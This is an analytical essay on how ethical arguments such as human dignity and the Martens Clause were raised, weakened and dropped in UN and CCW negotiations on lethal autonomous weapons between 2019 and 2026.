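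Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists ten delegations that spoke in the session: Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, San Marino and Switzerland. The United States, Russia, Israel and India spoke at other points in the consultations but not in this session. Campaign groups spoke after the states. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Mary Wareham said that the Martens Clause obliges states to take ethical concerns into account.

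Supporters of the argument also raised it outside the ethics session. In *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS*, a sympathetic account from Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2025) reported that human rights and dignity were a focus in every session, and that there were several calls to ban weapons that can target people. Costa Rica warned at the opening that when machines become arbiters of life and death, "humanity itself is placed at risk". Malawi said that algorithms would encourage killing based on skin colour, gender and race. Malawi's warning is mostly a form of the argument from mistakes, since it would not apply to a system without such biases.

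The doubters hardly mentioned dignity. A few delegations, which Acheson did not name, said that "faithful implementation" of international humanitarian law was enough. Others objected to the venue. Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed a parallel track in New York, and Australia, speaking for 21 states, said a process outside the Geneva group would be a step backwards.

States that objected to the venue did not necessarily reject the ethical case. *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025) lists France, Germany, South Korea and Sweden among the 21 that objected. All four were also on the ICRC's 2018 list of more than 30 states that had raised ethical concerns at CCW meetings. Germany had told the CCW in 2016 that it was unacceptable for an autonomous system to decide over life and death with no possibility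 of human intervention. The ethics session gathered support for the dignity argument but did little to test it, because the military powers most sceptical of new law did not speak.

### How the argument became a proposed rule

At the talks in New York, many states backed a "two-tier" approach, in which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* credited this approach to the ICRC. The ICRC (2021) had recommended prohibiting weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. For the second prohibition, it cited ethical reasons and the need to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and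 scale of use, and on the situations in which forces use them.

The ban on targeting people turns the dignity argument into a rule that negotiators can write down, but the rule seems to cover less than the argument does. A system that attacks tanks by recognising their radar signature would kill the crew without anyone having chosen that tank or that moment. The dignity argument seems to apply here as much as to an attack on soldiers in the open, yet the ICRC's rule would allow the attack, within limits. The law explains the difference better, because a tank remains a military target from one hour to the next, while a person may surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds and no longer be a lawful target.

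This legal reasoning is the basis of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in October 2025, with a revised version dated December. The ICRC argued that a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France take it as surrender while Canada and the United States take it as a request to talk. An army that sent out swarms of weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, and so break the rule against denying quarter.

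The ICRC took the same position in August 2026, when its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to add a ban to the Group's draft, which had none. The ban would cover systems triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the 1997 landmine treaty. The ICRC gave three reasons. Such weapons would risk violations of IHL, above all against the wounded and the surrendering. Police might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. And they could spread to armed groups and criminals. The paper mentions ethics only in a general reference to "humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns".

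The ICRC's legal submissions changed in emphasis, but there is no good evidence that the ICRC changed its view on the dignity argument. Its 2025 position paper expressly left ethics and the Martens Clause outside the paper's scope, but added that states must address ethical concerns as well as meet their legal obligations. The working paper refers back to that analysis, which helps explain its narrow focus. In an advocacy paper of June 2026, the ICRC (2026) still named the "ethical dilemma" of handing life-and-death decisions to machines.

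The ICRC could have argued from dignity in Geneva. Human Rights Watch did so in January 2026, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, where it called for the same ban and gave the loss of human dignity as one reason, alongside algorithmic bias. The ICRC's legal reasons may persuade more governments, since a state can accept them without taking a view on what dignity means. But its main legal reason depends on the limits of current sensors. If engineers built a system that reliably recognised surrender and injury, most of the IHL objection would no longer apply. The ICRC would then have to justify the ban by the risks of police use and proliferation, or return to the ethical argument it made in 2018.

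## Where ethics appears in the official texts

The final report that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026 contains no ban on targeting people and no mention of ethical considerations. Drafts had asked states to give ethics "due regard", but negotiators removed the phrase in the final week. The report probably still includes the Martens Clause among its general statements about existing law.

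The effect of ethical language depends on where it appears in a document. In a mandate, it defines what delegates are to discuss, and in a preamble, it helps readers interpret the rest of the text. It amounts to a request for government action only in an operative paragraph. None of the texts so far is a treaty, so even their operative paragraphs do not yet bind anyone.

### Guidance for the talks

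The Group agreed eleven guiding principles on LAWS in August 2019, and the CCW parties endorsed them that November. In the introductory sentence, the Group affirmed that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide its work. None of the principles themselves mentions ethics. The closest is the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. A state could follow all eleven without considering whether it is wrong for a machine to select a person as a target.

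The parties repeated the formula at their Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, still as guidance for a discussion. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) quotes the conference's decision.

The Group's 2023 report went further on substance but used legal terms. It concluded that "control" over these weapons is needed to uphold international law but, as Austria later pointed out, did not specify "human" control. Later that year the parties gave the Group its three-year mandate to formulate elements of an instrument. The mandate called for expertise on "legal, military, and technological aspects" and did not mention ethics. Under it, the Group also had to build on its earlier conclusions, so the 2019 formula had not lapsed, but no one had to act on it.

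### The General Assembly resolutions

Ethics has a firmer place in the General Assembly's texts, which can pass by majority vote. In resolution 78/241 of December 2023, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the challenges that LAWS raise "from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives". This request is in an operative paragraph, but it does not instruct armies. The preamble affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, a statement that never appeared in the Geneva drafts. The resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it.

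The Secretary-General's report followed in July 2024. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student debates, reproduces the report's summary, which describes the main part as a digest of governments' submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions". The ethical passages in that part record what states said and do not commit the Assembly. In his own conclusions, Secretary-General António Guterres repeated a call for a binding treaty by 2026. He had already gone further in October 2023, when he and the ICRC's president jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross".

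In December 2024 the Assembly passed resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution set up the May 2025 consultations, which included a session on ethics. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the next resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia.

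On Judge Shahabuddeen's reading of the Martens Clause, majorities of this size could be evidence of the public conscience. But the 1983 resolution he cited condemned nuclear war, while these resolutions call for reports, consultations and progress in Geneva and do not condemn the weapons. A government can vote for them because it wants the subject discussed, so they show wide concern, which is weaker evidence than a condemnation.

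### Drafting the Martens Clause in March 2025

Starting with its second session of 2024, the Group worked on the Chair's "rolling text", a draft in numbered boxes that the Chair revised after each round. Box II covered how IHL applies. Its fourth paragraph used the Martens Clause from the CCW's preamble but changed the opening so that the protection applied "in cases involving LAWS not covered by the CCW" or by other agreements. Delegations discussed it on 3 and 4 March 2025. The wording of quotations from the debate is approximate because the United Nations transcripts are machine-made and many delegates spoke through interpreters.

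Pakistan objected that the new opening implied that some LAWS would fall outside the CCW, which the Group had not settled. It proposed replacing "LAWS" with "weapons" or copying the preamble. The ICRC shared this concern, and Colombia and Panama also wanted to avoid suggesting such a gap. The clause is meant to deny that there are gaps in protection, but the new opening could have been used as evidence of one.

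The ICRC also explained more plainly than any other delegation why the clause belonged in the text. It welcomed the paragraph as recognition of the role of ethics in "underpinning and driving development of IHL". This claim about where law comes from fits any of the three readings of the clause, since even someone who thinks humanity and conscience have no legal force of their own can accept that they have inspired treaties.

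Britain's delegation had not been sure that the paragraph referred to the Martens Clause at all, and suggested cutting everything before "the civilian population" to make the reference clear. Russia agreed, arguing that the principle applies to every use of weapons, not only to the cases that the CCW leaves out. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, Mexico, Finland, France and Bulgaria also supported cutting some or all of the opening.

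On paper, the cut proposed by Britain and Russia would have made the clause broader than the one in the CCW. The opening words make the clause a fallback for cases that no treaty covers. Without them, it would place people under the protection of humanity and public conscience at all times, including where treaties apply. Both states probably saw the paragraph as a restatement of existing law that would impose no new obligations on them. They are unlikely to have meant to give ethics more legal force, since both had argued before the International Court of Justice for a narrow view of the clause.

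Sweden read out a full rewrite of the clause. In cases not covered by "the present instrument", people would remain protected by the "rules and principles" of international law derived from treaties, custom, humanity and public conscience. Sweden argued that the old wording, which mentions only principles derived from custom, does not reflect modern IHL, which has detailed rules and is largely written in treaties. Denmark, Norway and Brazil saw merit in the proposal. It would have kept humanity and public conscience as ethical standards but listed them after treaties and custom.

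Austria preferred the exact words of the preamble, which refer to "cases" and so cover methods of fighting as well as weapons. It then suggested going further with a "Martens Clause for the 21st century" that would address the risks of new technologies. This was the only suggestion in the debate that might have added something new about autonomous weapons to the clause, but Austria thought there was little interest in it, and no one took it up.

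Only Cuba thought the paragraph unnecessary, because a broader statement that international law applies to LAWS would already cover it. Finland linked the clause to ethics, saying that ethical considerations were relevant to assessing these weapons. Most of the others treated the paragraph as a drafting problem. The United States and Israel did not object to it, though they objected strongly to the next paragraph, on human control. Repeating the clause conceded little, because all the parties had accepted almost the same sentence when they joined the CCW.

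The Chair promised to look into the proposals, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a new version of Box II dated 5 March. By the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, the Chair had returned to the preamble's wording. Paragraph 5 of Box II applies the clause to cases not covered by the CCW and its protocols or by any other treaty. It no longer refers to LAWS, meeting Pakistan's objection. It leaves out Sweden's additions but keeps the opening words that Britain and Russia wanted to cut.

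### From moral consideration to "due regard"

Box III mattered more for the ethical case because it set out what states should do. The draft required a human to give moral and legal consideration to an attack. Introducing it on 4 March 2025, the Chair explained that this was meant to rule out "nominal human input", where a person merely approves what a machine proposes. Delegations broadly accepted the legal requirement, but some objected to putting moral judgement on the same level.

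The December text gave ethical considerations less weight than legal obligations. Paragraph 7A of Box III said that states should ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", "as well as ensuring due regard for ethical considerations". It did not specify who should consider ethics or which considerations were relevant, and "due regard" is a low standard that an army could perhaps meet with a paragraph in a training manual. The paragraph also used "should", where others used "must" or "it is prohibited". Still, it was the only place in the draft that asked governments to take ethics into account when they used these weapons.

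The term for the human role had also lost some of its moral tone. Many states had long preferred "meaningful human control". Switzerland said in the March debate that people valued the phrase partly for its "positive moral implication", but supported "context-appropriate human control and judgement" as something armies could apply. The campaign group Article 36 regretted losing that implication but accepted the compromise. Austria still wanted "meaningful" somewhere in the text, to exclude cases where an operator has a button to press but no real chance to decide.

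The December text mentions neither dignity nor human rights law. Colombia had asked for a reference to international law in general, while Mexico proposed a separate paragraph preserving other bodies of law, including human rights law. Portugal, Peru and Brazil wanted similar language. Russia replied that the Group had argued about this for more than ten years without agreeing, and should keep to IHL. The December text requires compliance with "international law, in particular IHL", which partly accommodates both sides.

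The December draft came closer to protecting people from machine targeting than its vocabulary suggests. Paragraph 7E recommended that states restrict the use of LAWS to "military objects". Read literally, this would keep the weapons from being aimed at soldiers, who are not objects. A recommendation whose stated purpose was to protect civilians was not the ban that the ICRC and Human Rights Watch wanted, but it would have covered many of the same attacks.

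By July 2026 that limit had disappeared from the text. In August the ICRC complained that removing it, and failing to ban the targeting of people, significantly undermined the text. It wanted a tighter limit than December's, to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. It reasoned that, unlike a tank, a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may no longer be a military objective when the weapon strikes.

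### The last week of the expert group

The July draft still contained a mild reference to ethics. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), described paragraph 36 as ensuring that a human can assess "compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations". The organisation asked states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and to leave a ban on targeting people and references to human rights law for later negotiations. Stop Killer Robots also pressed for negotiations based on the existing text.

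On 3 September the Chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems, because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language and a softer verb might weaken existing duties. The Chair's list of changes did not mention ethics. Delegations were to discuss the paragraphs on the human role informally that evening, and they probably removed the ethical phrase then or in later talks, which makes it hard to establish who objected to it and why.

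Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the final report "cuts the reference to ethical considerations". It blames Russia, the United States and other unnamed states for weakening the text, but doesn't say which of them opposed this phrase. The Group also narrowed the applicable law from international law generally to IHL, and removed references to design and development. Removing those references also has an ethical side, because Pakistan had argued in March 2025 that developers make "fundamental legal, ethical, and operational choices" long before anyone fires the weapon, for example about the data used to train a targeting system.

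The table compares the last three stages.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martens Clause | CCW preamble wording | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | For a human to assess | Removed |
| Human role | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | International law, in particular IHL | IHL |
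| Ban on targeting people | None | None | None |

The evidence that the Martens Clause stayed in the text is indirect but fairly good. The July draft has five paragraphs between the definition of LAWS and the first prohibition, the same number as in the December section that contains the clause. The Chair announced no change to the paragraph where the clause should be, and the paragraph numbers that Türkiye cited on the last evening still fit the same order. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause among the provisions lost. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the Chair mentioned any late addition of the word "dignity".

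Delegations had argued over the word order in the third row. In March 2025 the United States, which denies that IHL requires human control as such, asked for "control and human judgment", so that "human" would describe only the judgment. Human Rights Watch asked on 1 September for "human" to apply to both words. Türkiye and the Chair both used the US word order when they described the result. A state can now argue that the text requires control and, at some stage, human judgment, but not necessarily control by a human at the moment of attack.

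Some ethical ideas remained in legal form. The Chair said the adopted elements require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, and include measures on responsibility. This resembles the ICRC's 2018 argument about moral responsibility. However, the Group removed the more specific terms "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability", which would have helped a reviewer check whether people could understand the weapon's use and effects.

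The definition also relates to the dignity argument. The United Nations transcript shows that on 4 September the Chair recorded an understanding that a system stays within the definition if personnel name only a category of targets and the system decides which ones to attack. The Chair contrasted this with a case in which personnel have themselves identified a particular formation. Supporters of the dignity argument make a similar distinction between choosing a target and describing one. In the Group's text, however, the distinction only determines which weapons the rules cover and does not make either kind of attack wrong.

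Türkiye stated for the record that it joined the consensus because the elements create no new legal obligations. It read "must" as restating duties a state already has, and "control and human judgment" as adding no standard beyond existing IHL. The Chair then stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for finishing late without missing a deadline. The official adoption date is therefore 4 September, although the meeting ended early on the 5th.

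### The Seventh Review Conference

The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The Chair explained these two recommendations to the preparatory committee the following week (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Neither recommendation committed anyone to a treaty.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 CCW parties. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus.

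At the preparatory committee, Austria argued for a binding protocol. It said that another mandate for discussion would not resolve what the Group had failed to resolve, and that without common rules, differing national interpretations could undermine the law. It also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. The ICRC had already asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027.

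Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions. It said that existing law fully applies, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye had said on 4 September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Britain and China took intermediate positions. Both wanted a new mandate that built on the report and had wide agreement, but neither asked in that debate for the mandate to produce a treaty.

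The parties scheduled the conference for 16 to 20 November 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. It was to decide whether the next mandate would be for negotiation, as Austria wanted, or for further discussion, as Russia wanted. The Group's elements fit either mandate, because states agreed on them without deciding whether an instrument would be legally binding.

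The effect of any ethical wording depends on the legal form of the text, which is still undecided. A restored sentence on ethical considerations would be a recommendation in a political declaration, but in a protocol it could become a duty for the states that joined, if negotiators wrote it as one. They would first have to restore the sentence, and under the consensus rule any of the states that wanted it out in September could refuse again.
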